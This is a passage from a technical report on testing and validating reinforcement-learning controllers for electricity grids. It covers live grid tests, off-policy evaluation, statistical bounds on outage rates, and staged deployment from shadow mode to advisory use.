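A change of 20 megawatts is less than 1% of the line's capacity. Random-looking signals of this size roughly double the grid's natural background noise, which is enough for a precise measurement and hardly affects operation. BPA's published test plans go back to 2005. *Open-loop PDCI probing tests for the Western North American power system* (Trudnowski, Kosterev and Wold, 2014) summarises 56 tests on the actual grid over several years.

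Engineers wanted a controller that would damp the swings by adjusting the line's flow automatically, and they increased the size of the signals gradually. Trudnowski's *Open-loop testing results for the pacific DC intertie wide area damping controller* describes tests in which a prototype changed the flow by up to 125 megawatts in either direction. The control strategy drew on nearly a decade of simulation, analysis and tests on the real grid, and one requirement was that it "do no harm" to the alternating-current grid. Before the engineers let the controller respond to swings by itself, Pierre, Elliott and colleagues simulated the planned tests to look for unsafe behaviour.

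In the live tests that followed, the damping ratio rose from about 11% to 16%. At 11%, each swing is half as large as the one before, and at 16% it is 36% as large. Engineers had fixed the controller's settings beforehand, so it responded to the grid without learning from it.

### Braking-resistor tests

The same programme includes a much larger disturbance. Engineers connect a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor near the Chief Joseph Dam in Washington State for about half a second and watch how the resulting swings die down across the grid. Ernst and his co-authors trained a controller for this type of device in a simulator.

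The resistor absorbs only about 0.2 megawatt-hours in that time, roughly what an American household uses in a week. It would overheat within seconds if left connected, so a controller that acted every five minutes could not safely operate it without a faster device to disconnect it.

In the 2025 plan, engineers first measure the grid's natural noise at 18:10, then send a 20-megawatt probing signal for 20 minutes, and finally connect the resistor at 18:40. If the earlier measurements show that the grid is poorly damped, they have a good reason to cancel the larger resistor test.

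### Voltage reduction on alternate days

Distribution companies run tests that are closer to reinforcement learning. Many appliances use less electricity at a lower voltage, so a company can save energy by keeping a feeder's voltage near the bottom of its permitted range. The saving depends on what customers have plugged in. An electric heater with a thermostat, for example, draws less power at a lower voltage but stays on longer, so lowering the voltage may save nothing.

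To measure how much energy a lower voltage saves, a company runs the feeder at normal voltage one day and at reduced voltage the next, often for months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday gets both settings within a fortnight. Suppose consumption averages 2% less when the voltage is 3% lower, and weather gives the difference between neighbouring days a standard deviation of 4%. After five pairs of days, the standard error is 1.8%, too large to distinguish the saving from chance. After 30 pairs, it is 0.7%, small enough to detect the saving.

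Engineers prepare by finding the customers with the lowest voltage, usually at the far end of the feeder, and working out how far they can reduce the voltage. If a measurement there approaches the lower limit, they raise the transformer's tap setting again. The worst likely outcome is that some customers get low voltage for a while.

This is exploration on a live grid, because the engineers cannot predict the saving, so they lower the voltage to measure it. They already know that the voltage should stay within limits. A simple learning controller could run the same test. If it used the setting it rated best on 90% of days and the other approved setting on the remaining 10%, it would explore on about 36 days a year. After several years it would have a good estimate of the saving on that feeder, but would have learned nothing about other tasks, such as how to rearrange a substation after a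 line failure.

### The Baltic isolated-operation test

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected their grids from those of Russia and Belarus on 8 February 2025. They ran as an electrical island for about 29 hours to show that their three operators could control frequency and voltage by themselves, then synchronised with continental Europe through Poland on 9 February.

The operators had prepared for years. They had installed synchronous condensers, large rotating machines that help steady frequency and voltage without generating power, and Lithuania had tested isolated operation alone in April 2023. During the test, direct-current links to neighbouring countries could still exchange power with the isolated grid. The line to Poland was also ready, so the operators could join the continental grid early if they had trouble. The test ended without a blackout.

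About six million people live in the three countries, so a failure could have done more harm than most switching mistakes by a learning controller. The operators accepted the risk because they had studied the operation in detail and had to do it only once. Their success is little evidence for letting a controller learn by trial and error, since one that had to disconnect three countries thousands of times to learn how to run them would be unacceptable even if most attempts went well.

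### Online feedback optimisation in Switzerland

Since December 2022, a controller has adjusted solar inverters on a working distribution grid in northern Switzerland. The grid's operator, AEW Energie, supplies about 100,000 people. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the controller works and what happened in its first months.

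The controller uses online feedback optimisation. It measures the grid, takes a small step in the direction that should improve the result, and measures again. In the simplest version, the rule is

q(k + 1) = q(k) − α∇f(q(k))

where q is the reactive power requested from the inverters, f the cost to reduce, ∇f its slope, and α the size of the step. The controller stops changing q when the slope reaches zero or when a further step would break a limit.

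Suppose the grid needs 100 kilovolt-amperes of reactive power (kVAr), but the inverters deliver only 80% of what the controller requests. A plan calculated in advance would request 100 and get 80. A feedback controller that adds half of the remaining gap at each step requests 50 and gets 40, then requests 80 and gets 64, then requests 98 and gets 78. It eventually settles at a request of 125, which delivers 100, without identifying the cause of the shortfall.

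The step must be small enough for the controller to settle. If the controller in this example added three times the remaining gap, each error would be 1.4 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. *Online Feedback Optimization for Power Systems Operation* (Dörfler and Bolognani, 2025) presents a proof that such a controller settles if it acts slowly enough compared with the system it controls. The proof assumes that the system is stable by itself and responds in proportion to its inputs. Like the safe-exploration proofs, it therefore does not cover a line that a relay may disconnect.

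At AEW, the controller operates 16 inverters with a combined rating of 800 kilovolt-amperes, about 9 kilometres from the connection to the higher-voltage grid. It chooses among nine power factors, which determine how much reactive power the inverters produce or absorb for a given output. The higher-voltage grid's operator pays AEW a small reward when reactive power flows in the helpful direction and charges a larger penalty when it does not.

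The controller also needs an estimate of how much a small change in reactive power affects the voltage. Engineers calculated this sensitivity from a model and kept it fixed, so the controller adjusts its output but never revises its policy. Each step is meant to bring an improvement, not to gain information. Ortmann and colleagues mention versions that estimate the sensitivity from live measurements or don't need it, and these would come closer to exploration.

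### What the Swiss trial found

The field trial revealed problems that a simulator might have missed. In weak sunlight, the inverters sometimes pushed reactive power in the opposite direction to the one the controller had commanded. The standards in force when AEW's inverters were installed required them to follow such commands only above 5% of their rated output. The inverters also took about four minutes to respond to a new setting.

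The delay matters more for a learning controller than for the AEW controller. The AEW controller receives measurements once a minute, so it may have made several more changes before the effect of the first appears. A learning controller that linked each result to its latest action would misjudge what its actions do. Designers could allow for the delay once they had discovered it.

Ortmann and colleagues also concluded that future controllers should act at least every ten seconds. With a four-minute delay, a voltage violation could last four minutes, but the relevant standard allows only one. If the controller gets no measurements for five minutes, it switches the inverters to a state that engineers chose beforehand, in which they exchange no reactive power. The inverters switch to the same state if they lose contact with the controller.

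Claims about the controller's benefits go beyond what the trial tested. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Winners of the 2024 Watt d'Or awards* states that the algorithm can increase the capacity of AEW's grid by up to 10% without new lines. But AEW's grid had no voltage violations during the trial, so Ortmann and colleagues could not test whether the controller would prevent them. Their own figure of 9% comes from a separate analysis of how much more power a grid could carry. Dörfler and Bolognani write that the controller runs around the clock and makes money, but give no amount.

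Two other studies tested the method, but not on a public grid. In *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids*, Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues (2019) compared three controllers on what they call a real distribution grid, but the 2023 study classes this among tests in dedicated laboratories. In *Online Feedback Optimization for Subtransmission Grid Control*, Ortmann, Maeght and colleagues (2022) used a model of part of the French grid. Such tests can show that a controller works with real inverters or a realistic network, but no public customers depended on the result.

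### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking lets a controller find the slope it needs by experiment. The controller adds a small, regular wobble to its setting:

u(t) = û + a sin ωt

Here û is the current best setting, a the size of the wobble and ω its speed. Suppose the controller wants to reduce power losses J. For a small wobble,

J(u) ≈ J(û) + aJ′(û) sin ωt

where J′ is the slope. If losses rise and fall in step with the wobble, the slope is positive and the controller should lower û. It can calculate the slope by multiplying the measured losses by sin ωt and averaging over several cycles, which gives aJ′(û)/2. It needs no model of the grid.

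A controller that does this explores constantly, but engineers can choose *a* so that each trial stays small. The signals on the Pacific DC Intertie work similarly, but engineers interpret the response and decide what to do next.

Extremum seeking is hard to use on a whole grid. Dörfler and Bolognani describe it as suited to problems with few variables and no constraints, but grids have many of both. The wobble must also be large enough to measure. AEW's sensors send a new value only when a measurement has changed by more than 1%, so a smaller wobble might never appear in the control room. Extremum seeking has been tested much less on public grids than feedback optimisation, and its use there is still mostly a promising idea.

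### The Jiangsu prototype

The Jiangsu Electric Power Company runs the grid of a Chinese province with more than 80 million people. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, by Diao, Shi and colleagues, describes a prototype they deployed in the company's control centre. The prototype exchanges data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. In under 20 milliseconds, it can suggest actions that keep voltages within limits and reduce losses without overloading lines.

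The researchers tested the prototype through numerical studies of snapshots from a very large, real grid. A snapshot records the grid at one moment, so a power-flow program has to calculate what would have happened after a different action. The prototype's "periodic online training" probably also used simulated consequences, with fresh data from the control room, rather than exploration on the grid itself.

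Earlier work by several of the same researchers supports this interpretation. They worked at GEIRI North America, a research institute in California linked to China's State Grid, and called their design Grid Mind. A diagram in *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) shows the controller training on a grid simulator and a supervisor checking each suggested action before anyone carries it out. The design in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also has human operators verify actions first. The controller would then receive the result from the real grid and keep learning, but all the paper's tests used simulated power flows.

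These accounts do not show that any of the Jiangsu prototype's actions reached real equipment. Operators may have carried out some of its suggestions by hand, but the controller would then have learned only from actions that people had approved. The prototype is therefore not evidence that a controller has explored freely on a transmission grid.

### What live training would have looked like

The Grid Mind experiments give some idea of what would have happened had the controller trained on a live grid. Shi and Wang used a standard 14-bus test grid with five generators. The controller first chose every action at random, and the chance of a random action then fell by 5% after each episode, reaching 10% after 45 episodes and 1% after 90. In the related study by Diao, Wang and colleagues, rewards stayed relatively low for the first few hundred episodes.

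If each episode took five minutes, 300 episodes would take about a day and all 10,000 about five weeks. Training on a real grid would take longer because most five-minute intervals contain no voltage problem to correct. Still, the training time would be far less than the centuries some other training runs would take, so time alone would not rule out live training for this task.

The controller's behaviour on the first day would be a bigger problem. In the eighth episode, it needed two attempts to correct the voltages. Between the two attempts, it raised one generator's voltage setting from 0.975 to 1.05 times nominal and changed three others by 0.05. Each setting was within the permitted range, but large simultaneous changes could push voltages elsewhere outside their limits. Each of Shi and Wang's 120 actions assigned five different voltage levels to the five generators, so every action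 put one at the lowest permitted setting and another at the highest.

The risk remained after training. In one simulated test by Diao and colleagues, the exploration rate was only 0.001, but a single random action caused a sudden drop in reward, and the controller needed several more steps to fix the voltages. On a live grid with five-minute steps, that might have left some customers with the wrong voltage for a quarter of an hour or more.

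### Learned controllers on real equipment

Outside public grids, companies have used learned controllers on expensive equipment. In a later version of their review, Su and colleagues list the publicly known cases they found in the power sector:

| Equipment | How the controller learned or acted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Four gas turbines in Dubai | Used a simulated copy of the turbine | Potential for lower emissions and less seasonal tuning |
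| Google data-centre cooling | Chose settings every five minutes, which a local system checked | Lower energy use |
| Cooling at two commercial sites | Ran live with safety constraints | Energy savings of about 9% and 13% |
| Heating and ventilation in a 15,000 m² building | Trained in a simulated copy matched to real energy data | 54% lower spending |
| Four coal-fired power plants in China | Trained on one to two years of stored records | Combustion efficiency up by as much as 0.52% |

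These cases show that industrial companies will let a learned controller operate real equipment. They are weaker evidence that companies will let one explore, because several of the controllers learned mainly from simulators or stored records. The coal-plant controller trained entirely on records, and its live experiments lasted only 60 to 90 minutes. None of the controllers chose which lines to open on a public grid.

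Su and colleagues count every deployed controller as an example of safe reinforcement learning because they assume it must have avoided breaking constraints to be used. But a company might not publish violations, so the review is a better guide to where companies have been willing to use these controllers than to how safely the controllers behaved. It recommends starting with microgrids, buildings and programmes in which customers shift their demand, and moving to regional grids later.

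A grid operator can also use machine learning in a control room without letting it control anything. ERCOT's 2025 review lists two current uses in Texas. The first is forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the second is detecting unusual market prices.

### Why few operators take part

Operators have reasons besides danger to refuse live trials, so the small number of trials does not prove that they are dangerous. *Automatisierungslösungen mit Grid2050 ins Stromnetz bringen* (Sawicki and Ortmann, 2026) describes a Swiss research programme that contacted 300 distribution companies and held more than a hundred interviews. Medium-sized and large companies were sceptical of academic trials in live operation, and large companies also could not accept the requirement to publish all results. Small companies were mostly too busy with daily work.

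After two years, the programme chose the utility in Walenstadt, which has about 30 employees. Around 20 households agreed to share their data and let researchers control equipment such as heat pumps and car chargers. Researchers can also test algorithms on real data in a separate computing environment, without affecting the grid. This is a sensible place to begin, but researchers can learn little from 20 households about how a controller would behave on a transmission grid.

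In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write that control-room staff traditionally hesitate to accept new tools. A tool has to solve a real problem accurately and unambiguously, and staff must be able to take manual control if it fails. An untrained controller cannot meet the first condition, because it becomes accurate only after it has made mistakes. Engineers could meet this condition by training the controller elsewhere and allowing only small adjustments on the live grid.

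### How planned tests differ from exploration

Before a planned test, engineers predict a range of possible outcomes and check that the grid can withstand all of them. They may still be unsure of the exact result, which is why they run the test. The most important difference with an exploring controller is that it may try an action whose worst outcome nobody has calculated.

| Trial | Size | What people could predict | Way back | Who decided | Plausible harm from failure |
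|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific DC Intertie probing | 20 to 125 MW either way | Approximate response, from simulations and smaller tests | Stop the signal | Grid engineers and operators | Larger power swings |
| Chief Joseph resistor | 1,400 MW for half a second | Approximate response, from earlier tests | Disconnect the resistor | Grid engineers and operators | Large power swings, at worst a cascade |
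| Voltage reduction | A few percent on one feeder | Voltage, but not the energy saving | Raise the tap setting | Distribution company | Low voltage for some customers |
| Baltic isolated operation | Three national grids for about 29 hours | General behaviour, from years of study | Connect to Poland early | Transmission operators | Blackout in three countries |
| AEW feedback controller | 16 inverters | Direction of each effect | Stop exchanging reactive power | AEW | Wrong voltage nearby, or a penalty |
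| Jiangsu prototype | Voltage control on a provincial grid | Calculated effect of each suggestion | Reject the suggestion | Operators, in the Grid Mind design | Poor advice, or wrong voltages if staff followed it |
| Untrained topology controller (hypothetical) | One or more lines or substations | Little, without a separate calculation | Reverse the switching, if the grid is still intact | The controller | A cascade |

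The Baltic operators risked far more than an AEW-style controller would by trying random inverter settings, so the size of an action does not distinguish an operator's trial from a controller's exploration. A controller can also close a line it opened but cannot undo a cascade that began in the meantime, so reversibility is not enough to make exploration safe.

Planned tests also differ from exploration in their timing. Engineers can postpone a test if a power station is out of service or a storm is approaching. A topology controller with the usual idle rule would explore mostly when lines are already close to their limits.

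Planned tests are also rare. The 56 tests on the Pacific DC Intertie took several years, whereas an exploring controller would take 56 random actions in less than three weeks at the rate assumed earlier, about three a day. Even if none of the 56 tests caused an outage, the count alone would rule out only risks above about 1 in 19 per test. Engineers have much more confidence in the next test than the count alone would justify, because of their calculations and the small, known size of the signal.

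A learning controller could work under the same conditions. Engineers could give it a list of actions they had checked, cap the size of each change, and let it explore only when the grid had plenty of margin. They could also require a faster device to stop the trial if a measurement left its expected range. The voltage-reduction tests show that this can work for simple choices on a feeder. Checks for topology actions would have to cover each combination of switches and each likely failure.

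## Where training data and safety evidence come from instead

Planned live tests produce too few results to train a controller, and engineers keep most of them mild. Researchers cannot build a full-size copy of a grid in a laboratory, and operators can never take the whole grid out of service to test it, as Viebahn and colleagues point out. Developers therefore have to combine training data from simulators, operators' records, hardware test benches and a few live tests. They also have to combine evidence from several partial sources to show that a controller is safe.

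### What simulators supply

A simulator can supply millions of trials, including ones that end in a blackout. Elia Group, which runs transmission grids in Belgium and part of Germany, uses simulated trials to look for better topologies. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program that alters a grid's topology at random, calculates the resulting flows and builds on the arrangements that reduce overloads. It evaluates tens of thousands of arrangements per second. At 10,000 per second, it would evaluate the 600,000 arrangements in the earlier Dutch example in a minute instead of a week.

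The program runs a new search for each forecast and does not train a policy. A reinforcement learning controller does its trials in advance and can then select an action almost immediately, as long as the grid resembles the one it trained on.

Engineers can also simulate rare events. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) uses 4,507 simulated episodes on a 14-bus distribution network, each half a second long. Together they cover less than 38 minutes, but they include nine families of faults and eleven kinds of non-fault disturbance. Recording a similar collection on a real network of this size would probably take many years. The controller learns from this fixed archive, which contains only simulated data.

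Developers still need some assurance that the real grid would respond in the same way. Grid2Op, for example, omits relay settings and fast dynamics. Pan and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid. They hope to get models and data from operators and build digital twins, simulators that engineers keep matched to one system by comparing them with measurements.

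Such data are hard to get outside the companies. *PGLearn* (2025) is a toolkit for training models that choose generator output. It starts from snapshots based on real grids but adds synthetic time series because system operators do not publish detailed data. It varies the topology only by removing single lines or generators. Operators also switch several lines at once and rearrange substations, so the toolkit lacks many of the actions a topology controller would take.

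### What operators' records supply

Operators' records show how the real grid responded, including delays, customers' behaviour and relay trips that a simulator might miss. Viebahn and colleagues advise operators to start saving measurements, grid models, security calculations, market results and weather data before they know which projects will need them. The security calculations are particularly useful for a topology controller, because measured flows do not show that an action has removed the grid's N-1 security.

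Some industrial controllers have learned from records alone. The coal-plant controller that Su and colleagues describe used data from more than 800 sensors and optimised about 100 control variables. Plant staff and automatic devices probably adjust many of these variables throughout the day, so the records show the effects of many different settings. By contrast, transmission operators may open a particular line only a few times a year, usually in similar conditions.

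### A line that operators never open under load

Suppose operators opened line A 40 times in five years, always for maintenance on nights when demand was low. They never opened it when it was heavily loaded, because they expected the neighbouring lines to overload. A developer wants to use these records to evaluate a new policy that opens line A under heavy load.

The standard method is to reweight the records. Outcomes count for more if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the operators did, and for less if it would take that action less often:

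V̂ = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here V̂ is the estimated average reward and n is the number of records. For each record i, xᵢ is the state of the grid, aᵢ is the action that operators took and rᵢ is the reward that followed. Operators would take that action in that state with probability μ, and the new policy would take it with probability π.

The method works only if operators had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls this condition "full support" and shows that learning from records without it can fail badly. For line A under heavy load, μ is zero, so there are no outcomes to reweight.

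Suppose line A is heavily loaded in 5% of intervals, and the reward is 1 in the other 95%. Under heavy load, operators use redispatch, which lowers the reward to −2. Opening the line instead would give an average reward of −100, but nobody knows this.

| Policy under heavy load | Estimate from reweighted records | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch, as operators do now | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 | 0.85 |
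| Open line A | 0.95 × 1 + 0 = 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 |

The new policy never uses redispatch in these intervals, so the records from them get a weight of zero. The missing penalty therefore also counts as zero, and the dangerous policy appears better than the operators' own. The error equals the missing term, 0.05 × 100 = 5. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) derives the general result that the bias equals the expected reward on the actions the records do not cover.

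Longer records of the same practice would not help. If operators had opened the line on one in a hundred of these occasions, the estimate would be right on average but very noisy, because each opening would be given a weight of 100.

Grid operation is often close to the worst case for this method, because operators follow procedures and tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes records from a policy with no randomness as the strictest form of the problem. Its solution relies on the probability that people click on each item in a ranked list, such as search results, so grid engineers need another source of information about the actions missing from their records. The most obvious one is the physics of power flow.

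### Combining records with a simulator

Engineers can use the 40 night-time openings to correct a simulator, even though the openings do not show directly what happens under heavy load. Suppose line A carried 100 megawatts on one of these nights, and when operators opened it, the flow on neighbouring line B rose by 50 megawatts. If the simulator predicted a rise of only 40 megawatts, some of its line impedances or switch positions are probably wrong. Engineers adjust them until the simulator reproduces, say, 30 of the openings, then test it on the other 10.

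They can now simulate opening line A, which operators never tried. Line A carries 400 megawatts, and line B carries 240 and is rated for 420. If line B picked up 40% of line A's flow, the original share, it would rise to 400 megawatts, or 95% of its rating, and the action would look acceptable. With the corrected share of 50%, line B would rise to 440 megawatts, or 105% of its rating. The controller can learn from this simulated overload without anyone opening the line.

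The corrected share is still uncertain. If values from 45% to 55% fit the records about equally well, line B would end up at 100% to 110% of its rating. Viebahn and colleagues recommend accounting for such model errors during training. Developers could train the controller on many versions of the simulator, each with a different plausible share, and penalise any action that causes an overload in at least one of them.

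Calibration improves only the parts of a simulator that affect the recorded measurements. The share can change when another line is out of service. The night-time records also can't reveal that a relay trips line B at 103% of its rating, because line B never came near that level. Two simulators that differ only in this setting would match all 40 openings equally well, so engineers would have to get the setting from the relay itself.

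Researchers sometimes replace the physical simulator with a neural network trained on the records. Su and colleagues list this as one kind of data-driven environment. It can work well where nobody has a good physical model, such as for customers' behaviour. For line A under heavy load, however, the network would be extrapolating from quiet nights, and its predictions could violate the laws of power flow.

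### Test benches and planned live tests

On a hardware test bench, engineers connect a real relay, inverter or controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the grid in real time. The device receives the voltages and currents it would receive in service, and the simulation responds to the device's actions. This reveals delays, faulty software and commands that the device fails to carry out. Bench tests of the same inverter models might have revealed the slow and sometimes reversed responses that occurred in the Swiss field trial.

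Su and colleagues warn that measurement and communication delays can make a command arrive too late to work. In emergencies, a controller may have to respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds. Engineers can measure these delays on a hardware test bench, but the bench runs no faster than the real equipment. A controller that acts every five minutes makes only 288 decisions in a full day of testing, so benches are much better for correcting a simulator's assumptions about devices than for training a controller. They also contain only a few real devices, and the rest of the grid is simulated.

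Some laboratories test how people work with a new tool. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States has a research control room where its staff and Amazon Web Services plan to try AI tools in different scenarios, AZoM reported in July 2026. Such exercises can show whether operators understand a recommendation in time, but the emergencies are simulated.

Planned live tests cover the whole grid, including equipment that is missing from the simulator or modeled wrongly. Engineers choose the time and size of the disturbance, so they can separate its effect from ordinary changes in demand more easily than in routine records. A few dozen tests over several years would be a tiny training set, but engineers can use each one to correct a simulator that then supplies millions of trials. The simulator remains unproven for disturbances much larger than any engineers have tested.

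### The rule of three

Good training data can produce a good controller, but the operator still needs evidence that the controller is safe. The most direct evidence would be a long period of operation in which it caused no outages.

Suppose the controller causes outages independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an outage-free record would have only a 5% chance:

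e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

Under the "rule of three", an operator that sees no outages in T years can be 95% confident that the controller causes fewer than about 3/T outages per year. Showing that it causes fewer than one outage in ten years therefore takes 30 years without an outage. If the controller causes one outage during the trial, the requirement rises to about 47 years, and if it causes two, to about 63.

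A controller has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of meeting it. A controller that averaged one outage every 30 years would have only a 37% chance of running for 30 years without an outage. If it averaged one outage a century, the chance would be 74%.

The same arithmetic applies to simulated tests. The protection study set aside 225 episodes for its final evaluation, but only 11 of them contain no faults. A controller that made no wrong disconnections in those 11 episodes could still have a true rate of wrong disconnections as high as 24%. (The rule of three gives 27% because it is less accurate for small samples.) Developers can easily fix this by simulating more episodes, whereas an operator cannot speed up 30 years of live operation.

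Operators can shorten the wait by counting other evidence. Suppose engineers judge the simulation evidence to be as strong as evidence from S years of live operation without an outage, and express this as an exponential distribution for λ with mean 1/S. The bound after T live years then becomes 3/(S + T). With S = 20, ten live years would be enough. But S depends on how far engineers trust the simulator, and reasonable engineers might choose very different values.

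Another approach is to count events that are more common than outages. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, opening one for five minutes led to an outage about once in 26,000 trials, because another line had to fail in that time. If a controller removed N-1 security in this way 100 times a year, it would cause an outage about once in 260 years. Within months, the operator could measure how often the controller removes N-1 security, but would have to take the chance of a second failure from fault statistics and a model. The estimate would also miss any outage that does not begin with a loss of N-1 security in the model.

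### Pooling results from many feeders

A distribution company can collect operating experience faster by running the same controller on many feeders. With 128 feeders, it would accumulate 30 feeder-years in less than three months. If no controller had disconnected its feeder by then, the company could claim, at 95% confidence, that each controller disconnects its feeder less than once in ten years on average.

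After a full year without a failure on any of the company's 128 feeders, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/128 per feeder per year, or one failure in about 43 years. Across the whole company, the rate could still be as high as three failures a year. Pooling the feeders' records therefore shows that any one customer is unlikely to suffer a failure, but not that failures will be rare across the company.

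The calculation also treats the feeders as independent experiments, but they share a policy, suppliers, communications equipment and weather. Suppose the policy fails only when demand is higher than anything in its training data, and this happens in one summer out of ten. All 128 feeders go through the same summer, so a year of testing has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the fault, the same as with a single feeder. The company would need 29 years of testing to be 95% sure of seeing such a summer, and the controllers might then all fail on the same afternoon.

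Spreading the trial over regions with different weather would help, and so would bench-testing known shared faults, such as a wrong clock or a lost data link. The company could also install updates on a few feeders first, so that a bad update would not reach every feeder at once. But these measures work only for shared causes that someone has thought of.

Transmission operators have even less to pool. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of transmission control centres in the United States at about 140, including backups. If 60 different grids ran the same controller, they would accumulate 30 grid-years in six months. But each operator would probably train a controller for its own network, and a good record for one policy on one grid is little evidence that a different policy would work well on another.

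### A sequence of evidence

No operator can wait 30 years to start using a controller, so developers in other fields test new policies in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide, recommends testing a policy on unseen scenarios and under simulated stress, then running it beside the existing controller, and only then giving it control of a small part of the system. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a similar sequence, with a physical test bench after the simulator.

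For a grid, the stages could be as follows:

| Stage | What people do | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the policy on recorded days in a calibrated simulator | It would have coped with conditions that have already occurred |
| Contingency sweep | Simulate every listed failure after every permitted action | In the model, none of these failures would break a limit |
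| Hardware tests | Connect the controller to real devices and cut off its data | Devices carry out its commands in time, and the fallback works |
| Shadow mode | Let it choose actions from live data without carrying them out | It can handle live data and makes proposals that pass the checks |
| Advice | Let operators accept or reject its proposals | Staff can use it, and accepted actions have the predicted effect |
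| Limited authority | Let it carry out a few approved actions, with a fallback | Within these limits, failures are rarer than a stated rate |

The stages run from least to most potential harm from a mistake, so developers find as many faults as possible before customers depend on the policy. Developers who change the policy after a bad result should return to the first stage, because the change may have created a fault that the earlier stages would catch.

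### Replay and contingency sweeps

In replay, developers give the policy the recorded state of the grid and compare its choice with what operators did. Once the two differ, the rest of the record no longer applies, because the policy's choice would have changed what happened next on the grid. A simulator has to calculate those later states, so a good result is evidence about the policy only if the simulator is accurate.

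A contingency sweep covers failures that did not happen on the recorded days. For each line, the Elia program finds the highest flow after any failure on its list:

f_max = max |f(o)| over all failures o

The line is secure if f_max is within its limit. Checking every combination of 50 permitted actions, 1,000 recorded grid states and 3,000 possible failures requires 150 million calculations, or about 42 hours at a thousand per second. Checking every pair of actions as well would take about six more weeks. A short list of actions is therefore easier to check thoroughly and to learn from.

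The program first searches with simplified equations that ignore voltage, then checks the best candidate arrangements with a full power-flow calculation before operators see them. It can accept an arrangement that leaves some overloads, because operators can order redispatch afterwards. For busbar failures, it requires only that an arrangement be no worse than the existing one. It does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, so operators have to run further studies where necessary.

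These omissions matter because a topology that causes no overloads can still be unsafe. Rearranging a substation changes the current that flows during a short circuit. If that current becomes too large, a breaker may be unable to interrupt it, and if it becomes too small, a relay may fail to detect the fault. The German research project *InnOpTEM* compared four approaches to topology optimisation and found that operators would still have to check short-circuit currents, busbar faults and power shifting onto lower-voltage grids.

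### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a controller receives live measurements and chooses actions, but the existing control system or human operators continue to run the grid. Developers can check whether the controller works when data is missing or late, how quickly it chooses an action, and how often its choices pass a separate safety calculation. They can also use the controller's model to predict the effects of operators' actions and compare the predictions with the measurements.

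*LC-Opt* describes shadow mode as a way for operators to verify performance on real data without any risk, but they can verify only what the controller chooses, not what those choices would do to the grid. If the controller proposes opening line A and operators use redispatch instead, the measurements show only the effect of redispatch. The developer has to calculate the effect of opening the line in a simulator. Historical records have the same gap because, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states, they contain no information about the reward from actions never chosen.

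A high rate of agreement can hide this gap. Suppose the controller makes 105,120 decisions in a year and differs from the operators in 250 of them. It agrees with them 99.8% of the time, mostly because both leave the grid alone. But if lines are heavily loaded for only 1,051 of those decisions, and all 250 disagreements are among them, the controller disagrees with the operators in 24% of these cases, and the trial gives no direct evidence about any of the 250 proposals.

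The operators also keep correcting the grid. If the controller makes a poor choice at 14:00, the measurements it receives at 14:05 come from a grid that the operators have kept secure, so they don't show the results of its mistake. A policy that makes a small error at every step could look good in shadow mode and still make the grid insecure within an hour if it controlled the grid.

### Advice to operators

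When the controller gives advice, operators carry out some of its proposals and everyone can observe the results. Several programmes have reached this advisory stage or aim to, although not all use reinforcement learning.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program that recommends topology actions to TenneT's operators for the same day or the next. The program screens topologies with power-flow calculations. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), simple strategies from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%, but the tool covers only eight substations. Planners at two European transmission operators are evaluating the Elia program, which also searches rather than learns.

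In the United States, Siemens Energy is leading a topology control project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and Orlando's municipal utility. POWER magazine reported in July 2026 that the first phase will produce an open-source prototype, which the partners will test against traditional power-flow methods. The prototype will rank switching options by risk, technical constraints and operators' preferences, and people will review each option before acting. None of these descriptions includes a controller that learns by trial and error on the live grid.

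Operators need enough time to review the program's proposals properly. Westerbeck and colleagues report that topology planning typically takes about 45 minutes in Germany and that Belgian operators try to finish within 30. They therefore designed the program to deliver its results within 15 minutes. If a run takes the full 15 minutes, Belgian operators have about 15 more to examine the proposals, including any short-circuit or stability studies.

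The proposals that operators accept are a biased sample of all the proposals a controller makes, because operators try to reject the dangerous ones. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 would each have a 0.1% chance of causing an outage if carried out, and 100 would each have a 10% chance. Operators reject 90 of the dangerous proposals and, out of caution, 100 of the others. The average chance of an outage is then about 0.2% for the accepted proposals, compared with about 1.1% for all 1,000.

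| | Proposals | Expected outages | Outages per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by operators | 810 | 1.8 | 0.22% |
| All proposals | 1,000 | 10.9 | 1.09% |

If the company removed the operators based on the results of the accepted advice, the outage rate would be about five times what it expected. Those results measure the safety of the controller and the operators together, so they apply only while the operators stay.

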